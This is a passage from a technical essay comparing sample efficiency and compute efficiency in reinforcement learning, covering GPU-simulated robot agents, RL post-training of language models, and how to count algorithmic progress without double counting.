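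FastTD3 solved a range of tasks in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, in under three hours on one A100. Earlier agents had failed at many of the benchmark's tasks after 48 hours. When Seo and colleagues increased the number of updates per sample, the agent needed fewer samples but more hours of training, the same tradeoff as in the cheetah table.

An agent can reuse its data heavily even at a low σ. FastTD3 makes only two updates per 4,096 samples, but with batches of 32,768 it trains on each sample 16 times on average. It saves time by doing this work in a few large steps, which a GPU completes much faster than many small ones. The cheetah formula counts operations, so it is a poor guide to the fastest setting on a parallel machine. Even with δ at 10⁸, it puts the optimal ratio at roughly 0.13, because a lower ratio calls for larger batches, which take more operations. On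 a GPU, larger batches add relatively little time until the chip is fully occupied.

### The same agent with dear and cheap samples

FlashSAC, a robot-control agent from 2026, uses different settings for different simulators, and these settings show how strongly simulator speed affects the best use of data.

| Simulation | Parallel environments | Updates per sample (σ) | Batch size | Average uses of a sample |
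|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics on a GPU | 1,024 | 1/512 | 2,048 | 4 |
| Physics on a CPU | 1 | 1 | 512 | 512 |
| Camera images | 1 | 1/2 | 256 | 128 |

The last column is σ times the batch size. (The main text of *FlashSAC* gives a ratio of 1/512 for the GPU simulators, but its list of settings gives 1/1,024, which would mean two uses per sample.) On the GPU, FlashSAC makes few updates but uses a network of 2.5 million parameters, at least five times the usual size for such agents. In tests on four tasks, larger networks, larger batches and fewer updates per sample all shortened training.

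FlashSAC's developers compared it with PPO on 25 tasks in four GPU simulators. They gave FlashSAC 50 million samples per task and PPO 200 million, and PPO took about three times as long to run on the same type of GPU. FlashSAC therefore took only about a third more time per sample than PPO. It did slightly better than PPO on simple tasks, such as walking on four legs, and much better on humanoids and many-fingered hands.

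These are totals for whole runs, as in the comparison of EfficientZero with DQN. If PPO came close to its final score before the end of its run, the threefold difference is too large. In the harder tasks, PPO never reached FlashSAC's level, so we can't calculate a ratio for that level.

FlashSAC probably leads on hard tasks because a replay buffer contains a wider range of actions than the latest policy produces. In a task where a robot hand turns a cube, a million samples from FlashSAC's buffer covered a much larger part of the possible movements than a million new ones from its final policy. PPO would have to collect far more data to cover as much. *FlashRFCL* (2026) reports a similar result for agents trained on tasks with rare rewards, given one demonstration each. FlashSAC learned slightly faster than FastTD3 and with slightly fewer samples, while PPO failed completely.

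Old experience is still useful when new samples take almost no compute to generate, but fewer updates are worth making. An agent designed to make fewer updates can learn with fewer samples and in less time than PPO. PPO was faster in earlier comparisons largely because the other agents were set up for a single slow environment.

Some safeguards that help when data are scarce hurt performance when data are plentiful. In *WarpSAC*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined two that FlashSAC uses. One keeps the network's weights at a fixed scale after each update. The other trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate, which prevents the agent from overrating actions it has seldom tried. With GPU simulators, the agent has tried most kinds of action many times, so the safeguards mainly stop it from estimating values accurately. Dropping both and drawing recent samples more often raised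 the average height of the learning curve by 23 per cent across 14 GPU tasks. In a task where a humanoid carries a box, the success rate rose from 19.8 to 96.4 per cent. In nine slower CPU tasks, WarpSAC kept both safeguards and gained 4.5 per cent from the change in sampling.

### Samples and hours at equal skill

The most direct comparisons at equal skill involve real robots, because developers can keep training in the simulator until the robot walks. Nearly all such runs use a single GPU, so training hours equal GPU-hours.

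| Comparison | Samples | Training time | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashSAC and PPO, 25 simulated tasks | 50 million and 200 million | 1 to 3 | FlashSAC equal or better |
| FlashSAC and PPO, humanoid on flat ground | – | 20 minutes and 3 hours | similar |
| FlashSAC and PPO, humanoid on stairs | – | 4 hours and nearly 20 hours | similar |
| WarpSAC and FlashSAC, humanoid on flat ground | – | 35 minutes and about 55 minutes | both walk |

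A dash means the paper gives no number. The 55 minutes follow from WarpSAC's reported saving of 36.4 per cent. Times from different papers are not comparable because the chips and training tasks differ. For example, FlashSAC's own developers needed only 20 minutes for walking on flat ground. The time in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), which uses FastTD3 and a related agent, FastSAC, is not comparable either.

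Equal skill is also hard to define, because two agents can have the same score in the simulator when only one is fit to control a robot. Seo and colleagues found that a reward function tuned for PPO gave a natural walk with PPO but an unusable one with FastTD3, which swung the robot's arms too abruptly. With stronger penalties, FastTD3 walked smoothly, but PPO trained slowly and walked too slowly. FlashSAC's developers likewise used different reward weights for the two agents in their robot tests.

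## Language models trained on their own attempts

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of human writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The model writes several attempts at a task such as a maths problem, and a program scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The problems come from outside the model, but it writes the attempts itself, so producing this training data takes computation, as it does in self-play.

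In game terms, the state is the text so far and each token is an action. The reward usually comes only at the end, so thousands of tokens share one result, as the positions in a game of Go do. A sample in this kind of training is therefore best defined as one whole attempt, or rollout.

GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

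Suppose the model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

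### What it takes to write an attempt

In the equation C = D × (g + σu), D is now the number of attempts, g is the computation to write and score one attempt, and u is the computation for one update. The ratio of updates to attempts, σ, is usually tiny. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used batches of 768 attempts (16 at each of 48 problems) and trained on each attempt once, so σ was 1/768. Most developers do much the same. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes current practice as overwhelmingly on-policy.

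*ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that generating the attempts can take around 80 per cent of training time. Generation should account for only about a quarter of the arithmetic operations, however, because generating a token takes one forward pass and training on it takes about as much arithmetic as three.

The two figures differ because a model generates tokens one at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each one, which leaves most of its arithmetic units idle. During training, the chip can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together. If both figures hold, a GPU does about 12 times as much arithmetic per second during training as during generation. GPU-hours are therefore the better measure of compute efficiency here, and by that measure g dominates, as it does in AlphaZero.

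Scoring also adds to g. A program needs almost no computation to compare a number with the right answer, but some tasks need another language model to grade the attempts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes scoring in the compute budget, along with model size, attempts and updates.

### Faster learning or a higher ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out which changes to the training method save computation. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems. Every 100 updates, they measured how often it solved 1,000 other problems from the same collection, and they fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

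R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after computation C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Send new weights to the writing GPUs after every update, even in the middle of an attempt | about the same | higher |
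| Use a different loss (CISPO instead of DAPO) | higher | higher |
| Calculate the last layer more precisely | 0.61 instead of 0.52 | – |
| Allow 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | higher | lower |
| Use larger batches | higher | lower at first |

The first change saves GPU-hours mainly because chips spend less time idle. It can therefore improve compute efficiency even if the model needs as many attempts as before. The last two changes look wasteful in short training runs but are worthwhile in long ones.

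Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL. When they reversed one setting at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. For example, B was 1.77 with the DAPO loss instead of 2.01. They also fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half.

It is hard to express a gain in efficiency as one number when recipes have different ceilings. With B = 2, reaching 80 per cent of the possible gain takes twice C_mid, 90 per cent takes three times and 99 per cent takes ten times. If one recipe has a ceiling of 0.52 and another has a ceiling of 0.61, the computation the first needs, relative to the second, grows without limit as the target approaches 0.52. Only the second can reach targets above that. KataGo's fifty-fold saving avoids this problem because it refers to a single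 level of play, that of ELF.

The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most developers stop training long before the ceiling appears, and that a straight line against the logarithm of computation fits their results just as well. Both the line and the curve predicted maths scores reliably up to about twice the computation used for the fit, but they were less reliable for coding and planning.

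### More attempts per problem, and larger models

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how to divide a fixed budget of attempts:

C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of problems in a batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. Computation is measured in attempts, so sample efficiency and compute efficiency are the same by definition. This measure is reasonable when writing the attempts takes most of the computation, though it counts long and short attempts equally. Counting tokens instead gave similar rules.

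The best number of attempts per problem, n, rose with the budget and then levelled off. On easy problems, with 32 problems to a batch, Cheng and colleagues tried up to 2,048 attempts per problem, but 512 remained the best choice at the largest budgets. More attempts made the model more consistent on easy problems and helped it find rare solutions to hard ones. A larger n means fewer updates per attempt, so the best σ falls as the budget grows, as Rybkin and colleagues found for simulated robots.

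Increasing a model's size can improve sample efficiency while reducing compute efficiency. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems. Throughout this range, larger models learned more from the same number of problems. At small compute budgets, however, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one because each update took less computation, so it could make more of them.

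### Reusing old attempts

Writing attempts takes most of the time, so using each attempt more than once could save both samples and computation. Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026) tested this with a replay buffer in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a summary of their work, describes a system with eight GPUs. Without replay, six GPUs wrote attempts and two trained the model, which is the best split if writing an attempt takes three times as much GPU time as training on it. With replay, five wrote attempts and three trained the model.

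Each update then took about 2.7 units of GPU time instead of 4, a third less, where one unit is the time for the training itself. The model trained on each attempt about 1.8 times on average. On maths problems, a well-chosen buffer reduced the computation for writing attempts by up to 40 per cent without lowering accuracy. It also helped prevent the collapse in performance that sometimes follows a long run.

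Under simplified assumptions, the best average number of uses is

y = √( μ / (ρ + 1/x) )

μ is the compute needed to write an attempt divided by the compute needed to train on it once, x is how many updates an attempt stays in the buffer, and ρ measures how much the stored attempts resemble each other. With μ = 4, x = 4 and ρ = 0, the best number of uses per attempt is four. If writing took four times as much compute and the buffer stayed the same, the best number would only double, because repeated attempts add less and less new information.

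Reusing old attempts carelessly can cancel the saving. When Tian and colleagues simply reused a fixed share of the attempts from the previous update, learning slowed and the final model was worse. They also cite an earlier method, RePO, which sometimes beat GRPO but took about 15 per cent longer to train because of its additional updates. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds old attempts with large advantages to each batch of new ones and discards old attempts above a certain age. It outperformed GRPO on maths at three model sizes, but each batch still needed a full set of new attempts and took more computation to train on.

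Tian and colleagues' system, ReFlow, uses old attempts to replace some new ones rather than to supplement them. Up to half of a batch can be old attempts, but none may be more than one version of the model behind, and each counts half as much in the loss as a new one. Training throughput was up to 2.06 times that of other systems. This overstates the gain in learning because throughput includes reused tokens, from which the model learns less than from new ones. Some of the gain also came from moving GPUs between generating attempts and training as needed. At least part of the saving was real, though, because ReFlow reached similar rewards in less time.

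Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, changed the loss so that training depends less on fresh attempts. Their method, OAPL, trains the model until each attempt y satisfies

β × ln( π(y) / π_old(y) ) = r(y) − V

π_old is the version of the model that wrote the attempts, π is the version in training, and r is the reward. V is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the attempts at a problem, and β limits how far the model may move. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and β = 1, V is 0.36. The target is then to make each correct attempt 1.9 times as likely as before and each wrong one 0.7 times as likely, which would raise the success rate from 25 to 48 per cent. This target stays the same however far the model has already moved, so old attempts remain usable.

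OAPL worked even when the model writing the attempts was 400 updates behind the model being trained. On a coding benchmark, it matched DeepCoder, a model trained with a version of GRPO, using about a third as many attempts. If writing attempts had taken 80 per cent of DeepCoder's GPU time and nothing else had changed, this would save about half of the total GPU time. But Ritter and colleagues counted attempts, so their threefold saving shows a gain only in sample efficiency.

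### Learning from the last batch alone

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, trained new models entirely on saved attempts. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 1,000 updates and saved all its attempts. They then started again from the original model and repeated the same reinforcement learning updates on the saved attempts. The new model's accuracy on a maths test rose at first but fell almost to zero by update 100.

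Subtracting the average reward causes the collapse. The subtraction has no effect on average while the model trains on its own attempts. Once the new model differs slightly from the one that wrote the attempts, the subtraction pushes it further from that model with each update.

Sheng and colleagues avoided this by dropping the rewards and training a new model to imitate every saved attempt, correct or not. With one update per batch, in the original order, the new model followed the first model's whole learning curve. On four tests, the average gap between the two curves was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points. When they reversed the order, accuracy on the maths test rose from 57 to 70 per cent in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57 as the new model imitated earlier and earlier versions of the first.

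Training the original model on only the last batch of attempts was often enough to bring it close to the fully trained model. On a set of logic puzzles, the original model scored 71.9 points below the trained one. Repeated updates on the last batch, which contained 0.1 per cent of all the attempts, reduced the gap to 0.9 points. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to come equally close on school maths.

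This shows that most of the computation went into finding better ways to answer, and very little into learning them once good examples existed. The number of samples a model needs therefore depends heavily on their source. The result is not a thousandfold gain in efficiency, because producing the last batch required the 999 updates before it. Sheng and colleagues also used one model's attempts to train another, which can save a lot of computation when several models are trained in the same skill.

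### The dispute over sample efficiency

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a language model very little information for the computation it takes. He estimates that during most of a model's initial training, each token of ordinary text provides about 3 bits of new information. A reinforcement learning task graded only as success or failure provides at most one bit per attempt. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in initial training. If it is a million tokens long, the figure is about 3 million times less.

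A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information per attempt, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the result provides 0.47 bits on average, and at 99 per cent it provides 0.08. Partial scores can provide more, much as KataGo's ownership and score targets added information to the result of each game.

Ord stresses that these are limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn, and that some bits are worth far more than others. Sheng and colleagues saved the attempts from their training run, and the last maths batch had 4,096 of them. If all 1,000 batches were that size, the rewards in the whole run came to at most 4.1 million bits, or half a megabyte, yet they were enough to raise accuracy from 57 to about 70 per cent. The rewards only had to indicate which solutions to favour, because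 the model could already write correct ones some of the time.

Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning greatly improves the skills it targets but does little for others. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Their models, trained only on maths, improved on maths tests of varying difficulty but gained very little in coding or science, and the larger ones became worse at logic puzzles. Training on a wider mixture of tasks might give broader results, though.

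In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He thinks it is unclear whether models learn much more from each example than they did a few years ago. He describes reinforcement learning as a way of making data, in which a developer uses a lot of computation to find attempts that pass a test and then trains the model on them. He estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

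Patel doubts that larger models can close this gap. In the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, one part of the error shrinks with more parameters and another with more data. For a model with the best balance of parameters and data, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed for the same error by a factor of only (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

A common reply is that such comparisons ignore what people have already learned. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Dubey and colleagues (2018) showed the value of such knowledge by changing a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects or ladders. The time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Similarly, language models can learn a new notation from a single example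 after their initial training.

This reply explains a good part of the gap but not all of it. Patel points out that deaf and blind people, who take in much less sensory data, are just as intelligent. He adds that a trained model still needs examples from hundreds of experts to learn a new professional skill, whereas an educated person does not.

Even so, he doubts that the gap matters much for common office tasks. A company trains a model once and uses it in billions of sessions, so it can afford very inefficient training. The gap matters more for jobs that constantly involve unfamiliar problems, because developers can't prepare examples of those in advance. The methods most likely to reduce the need for examples, such as learned world models and repeated searches of old experience, also tend to use more computation per example, as EfficientZero did. In maths and programming, where a computer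 can score a new attempt directly, developers have had little reason to use extra computation to reduce the number of examples.

### Tasks and graders

The rules of Go give a self-play program a starting position and a way to score each game. A language model training on its own attempts also needs problems to work on and a reliable way to score its answers, and more computation does not automatically provide either.

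Problems also stop being useful once a model always solves them, because new attempts have no advantage to learn from. ScaleRL therefore permanently drops any problem that the model has solved at least 90 per cent of the time. *Prompt replay* (2026) instead stores the most useful problems and has the model write new answers to them later. This raised accuracy faster at first, but ordinary training eventually caught up. Tan and colleagues found that a model could go through the same problems up to 25 times, writing new attempts each time, with no significant loss compared with an equal number of different problems, but that it overfitted at 100 times.

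The earlier equation therefore needs another term:

F = D × (g + σu) + K × p

K is the number of different tasks, and p is the price of one task and its grader, in the same units as the computation. Spread over all D attempts, the price per attempt is δ = K × p / D. If an expert charges $100 to write a task, and the model makes 16 attempts at it on each of 25 passes through the data, the task adds 25 cents to each of the 400 attempts. Making more attempts lowers this price but increases the computation, and it stops helping once the model has learned what it can from the task.

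Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Zhao and colleagues, tries to train a model without any human-written tasks. One model invents programming puzzles and solves them, for example by predicting what a short program will print, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The model gets a higher reward for inventing puzzles that it can solve only occasionally, so their difficulty rises with its ability. This is close to self-play in Go, with the interpreter in place of the rules. The system still starts from a model trained on human text, and it works only for tasks that a program can check. For legal documents or business reports, companies still pay specialists to write the tasks and the grading criteria. Patel says this industry already earns billions of dollars a year.

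## How these gains should be counted as algorithmic progress

KataGo used fewer GPU-years than the program it overtook, EfficientZero used fewer frames, and OAPL used fewer attempts at programming problems. The units and baselines differ, so these savings alone don't show how much the algorithms have improved. Researchers who track AI progress have several ways to measure algorithmic improvement, but they designed most of them for systems that learn from a fixed dataset.

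### Existing measures

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the arithmetic operations needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the number had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period.

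OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, published similar estimates for games. AlphaZero matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a year later with an eighth of the computation. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, was overtaken within three months by a successor that used a fifth of the training computation. The Dota gain owes a lot to hindsight because, as Dorner notes, the developers kept improving the network during the original run, while the successor had the final design from the start.

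Dorner applied the same approach to samples, using published training curves to find how many frames each new agent needed to match an older agent's median score on 57 Atari games. The lowest frame count halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on which older agent set the target. The halving time was 11 months for DQN's score and 18 months for C51's higher score. In simulated control tasks, it was 5 to 24 months for agents that receive exact positions and speeds, and 4 to 9 months for agents that receive only images. Such rates cannot last, because at the rate for one walking task, a single sample would be enough within six and a half years.

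Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to separate savings in computation from savings in data. They fitted the accuracy of more than a hundred image classifiers with the equations

accuracy = S(C_eff) × S(D_eff)

C_eff = a₁ + a₂ × (year − 2012) + a₃ × ln(operations)

D_eff = b₁ + b₂ × (year − 2012) + b₃ × ln(images)

S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so a shortage of either computation or data keeps accuracy low. The coefficient a₂ measures how much a year of better algorithms adds to effective compute, and b₂ does the same for effective data. They estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. Their estimate of b₂ was too small to distinguish from zero.

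The usual measure for language models is effective compute, which the research institute Epoch AI defines in a February 2026 essay as training computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms or data. By this definition, KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years were equivalent to about 70 of ELF's GPU-years. The essay estimates the efficiency gain for language models at around tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates it at about sixfold.

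### When the two efficiencies coincide

For an agent that makes its own data, the equation C = D × (g + σu) connects Hernandez and Brown's measure with Dorner's. Let k stand for g + σu, the total computation per sample. If an old program needs D₀ samples to reach some level and a new one needs D₁, then

C₀ / C₁ = (D₀ / D₁) × (k₀ / k₁)

The gain in compute efficiency equals the gain in sample efficiency multiplied by the saving in computation per sample, k₀/k₁. If g, σ and u all stay the same, this ratio is 1 and both efficiencies rise by the same factor.

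Otherwise gains in sample efficiency and compute efficiency can differ widely, as they do with more reuse or shorter searches. A faster simulator lowers only its own part of g. If simulation makes up 80 per cent of k, a simulator that needs a tenth of the computation reduces k to 28 per cent of its original value, so total computation falls by a factor of 3.6 while sample efficiency stays the same. In AlphaZero, a faster simulator would save almost no computation.

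The table compares the main cases on this basis.

| Program and baseline | Samples | Computation | Equal performance? | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, ELF OpenGo | about 1/5 of the games, if ELF played as many as AlphaZero | 1/50 | yes | fewer games, and much less computation for each |
| Braun's chess program, AlphaZero | 1/14 of the games | under 1/100 for self-play | no, weaker | unknown |
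| MuZero Reanalyse, MuZero | 1/100 of the frames | probably no higher | no, lower score | fewer frames at a lower level |
| EfficientZero without off-policy correction, MuZero Reanalyse | same | about the same | no, higher score | both efficiencies, by an unknown factor |
| EfficientZero, DQN | 1/500 of the frames | roughly 6 to 11 times as many operations | roughly | computation in place of samples |
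| Kielak's retuned Rainbow, SimPLe | about the same | under a day instead of three weeks | roughly | less computation per sample |
| Control agents with σ = 8, same agents with σ = 1 | 28% fewer | 2.2 times as much for training | yes, by a fitted formula | more reuse |
| FlashSAC, PPO | 1/4 | 1/3 of the GPU time | equal or better | both efficiencies |
| OAPL, DeepCoder | 1/3 of the attempts | not reported | yes, on one coding benchmark | fewer attempts |

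For KataGo, the equation gives roughly 50 = 5 × 10. For FlashSAC, whose samples each took more GPU time than PPO's, it gives 3 = 4 × 0.75. EfficientZero used 500 times fewer frames than DQN but 3,000 to 5,500 times as much computation per step, so it used more computation overall.

When two programs perform differently, the ratios don't measure how much more efficient one is, although they sometimes still show which one is more efficient. For example, EfficientZero scored higher than MuZero Reanalyse with the same number of steps and about the same computation, so it would presumably have reached the older program's score with fewer steps and less computation.

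### Counting the same saving twice

Hernandez and Brown similarly split their 44-fold gain into fewer passes through the training images and fewer operations per pass. They call the reduction in passes "data efficiency", although every network trained on the same images.

| Network | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
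| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed one-eleventh as many passes as AlexNet but 2.6 times as many operations per pass. EfficientNet needed fewer of both than AlexNet, making it 22 times as data-efficient and 44 times as compute-efficient. Multiplying these two figures to get 968 would count the reduction in passes twice, since the 44 already includes it.

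Savings in samples and computation should not be multiplied together, because the computation for a full training run already reflects any saving in samples. KataGo's fiftyfold saving in computation includes the effect of its fivefold saving in games, so multiplying them to get 250 counts the saved games twice. EfficientZero used 500 times fewer frames than DQN and about an eighth of the GPU-hours, but for the same reason it was not 4,000 times as efficient.

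Two gains can safely be multiplied when neither includes the other. The saving in samples can be multiplied by the saving in computation per sample, because total computation is the product of the two quantities. Savings in operations can also be multiplied by hardware gains. If a task needs 44 times fewer operations and each operation costs an eleventh as much, the task costs 484 times less.

### Three counting rules

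Measured by total computation, KataGo improved on ELF by a factor of 50, while EfficientZero's gain over DQN was a factor of 0.09 to 0.17, which is a loss. Measured by samples, KataGo's gain was a factor of 5 if a sample is a game, or 17 if it is a position, and EfficientZero's was a factor of 500. The choice of measure therefore determines which program made the greater advance and whether EfficientZero improved on DQN.

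A compromise is to count computation and put a price on samples:

F = C + x × D

Here x stands for everything a sample involves besides computation, such as wear on a robot, expressed in units of computation. In Rybkin and colleagues' budget, δ covers everything except the updates, so δ = g + x. The total computation already includes g, so adding δ instead of x would count g twice.

With this rule, the gain is a weighted average of the other two:

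F₀ / F₁ = w × (C₀ / C₁) + (1 − w) × (D₀ / D₁)

The weight w is the share of the new program's budget spent on computation, C₁ / (C₁ + xD₁). If samples cost nothing extra, w is 1 and only the compute gain counts. As samples become more expensive, w approaches 0 and the overall gain approaches the sample gain. If samples made up half of KataGo's budget, its overall gain over ELF would be 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 5 = 27.5. The gain is always between 5 and 50, so KataGo is more efficient than ELF whatever a game costs.

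Whether EfficientZero used less total compute than DQN depends on how much compute each game step takes. By the earlier estimate, DQN's training took as much arithmetic as 1.65 billion runs of DQN's network, and EfficientZero's took the equivalent of 10 to 18 billion. DQN also played 49.9 million more steps. The totals are equal if each step takes as much compute as about 165 to 330 network runs, or roughly two milliseconds of work for one of EfficientZero's GPUs. A simulated Atari game can easily run faster than that, in which case DQN used less compute overall.

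A real console takes 67 milliseconds per step. If a GPU had to wait while a single console played, DQN's 50 million steps would take about 925 hours. EfficientZero would need about 30 hours, 28 for computation and two for play, so it would be about 30 times faster.

| Counting rule | KataGo and ELF | EfficientZero and DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation | 50 | 0.09 to 0.17 |
| Samples | 5 (games) or 17 (positions) | 500 |
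| Computation plus priced samples | 5 to 50 at any price, counting games | 1 at about 2 milliseconds of GPU time per step, about 30 at console speed |

These numbers rest on rough estimates, but errors of two or three times would not change the pattern.

For a program that will only act in a simulator, counting total computation is the best of the three rules, because generating its samples takes only computation. Counting samples alone also makes it too easy to show progress. An agent can do better with the same number of samples by training more often on each one, as the retuned Rainbow did, without any new algorithm.

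The priced rule covers both situations but requires a price per sample, which differed by a factor of 40 among Fu and colleagues' simulated tasks alone. Researchers don't have to settle on one price, however. If a paper reports the ratio of samples and the ratio of computation at equal performance, along with the new program's computation per sample, readers can calculate the gain at any price.

### The choice of score and scale

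All three rules compare programs at a chosen level of performance, and the choice can change the result considerably. Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet for 90 passes through the training data, but it had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. For other models, lowering the learning rate more smoothly often increased the measured gain by two to four times, without meaningfully affecting final accuracy.

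Erdil and Besiroglu found that estimates made this way can vary about tenfold between easy and difficult accuracy targets. Old models can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so the new algorithm seems to save little. They might need almost unlimited computation to reach a difficult one, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to the new algorithm. KataGo's factor of 50 therefore applies only around ELF's level. The factor might be smaller at amateur level and far larger at the level of KataGo's current networks.

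Some algorithms also become more useful as training compute grows. Epoch AI's essay describes an experiment in which transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs, which were common in earlier language models, with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Researchers who measured this gain each year as budgets grew would have seen steady algorithmic progress even if nobody had changed the algorithm. Go-Exploit may be an example of the reverse, since its lead over AlphaZero shrank during training.

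*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a way to check whether an algorithmic gain depends on scale, using invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the old algorithms would need 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, the gain is a factor of about 3.3. The company can then use the new algorithms to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the smaller model, the gain at the old scale is 2.5, and the difference comes from the larger budget. The same check would work for self-play, by comparing two programs at several levels of strength.

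The type of score also matters, because pretraining loss does not measure improvements made after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published this loss for Anthropic's models. It measures how well a language model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, the loss was 0.279 for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's internal index of capabilities rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5 across the three models, because they were improved after pretraining.

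### Engineering, tuning and knowledge of the game

Better engineering can lower the cost of training without changing what the program learns or how it learns. Hernandez and Brown give the example of a public image classification contest, in which the cost of reaching a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only about tenfold, and over a longer period. Cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and better use of each chip explain much of the rest.

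Counting operations removes most of the effects of hardware and engineering. For KataGo the choice of measure hardly matters, since GPU time and Wu's count of network runs, weighted by network size, both give a gain of about 50 times. For EfficientZero, counting operations turns an eightfold saving over DQN into a loss, so hardware and engineering account for a factor of roughly 50 to 90 between the two counts. Moving a physics simulator to a GPU creates a similar gap, because it can save many hours while doing much the same arithmetic.

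Engineering can also lead to double counting. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, gives the example of a company that uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, and difficulties connecting them reduce this to 40 per cent. Its engineers then restore it to 60 per cent. They could claim a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone measuring the growth in the company's computation has already counted that gain, since the calculation assumes the new chips work as well as the old ones.

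Tuning is harder to separate from algorithms. Dorner notes that retuning made Rainbow more than ten times as sample-efficient when data were scarce. Dorner's measure counts all of this as progress, and for people who use the agent, it is. But it is a poor basis for predicting further gains, because the gain from tuning the same settings for the first time can't be repeated.

Game-specific knowledge is a similar case. If KataGo's Go-specific inputs and optimisations saved as much over the full run as in Wu's two-day tests, the gain from everything else would be a factor of about 32 (50 / 1.55), or about 20 also excluding the ownership and score targets. The full factor of 50 is the right figure for someone who wants a Go program, but a factor between 20 and 32 is a better guide to what the methods might save elsewhere. Even that range is optimistic for chess, where Braun had to drop or change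 several of the methods.

### Samples that will be expensive later

Counting only computation can undervalue methods developed in simulators for later use in the real world, which is why Dorner studies sample efficiency. A method like EfficientZero may use computation inefficiently on Atari and still be worth developing if a similar method is later used to train a robot. The priced rule can account for this by using the cost of a sample in the intended setting rather than in the simulator.

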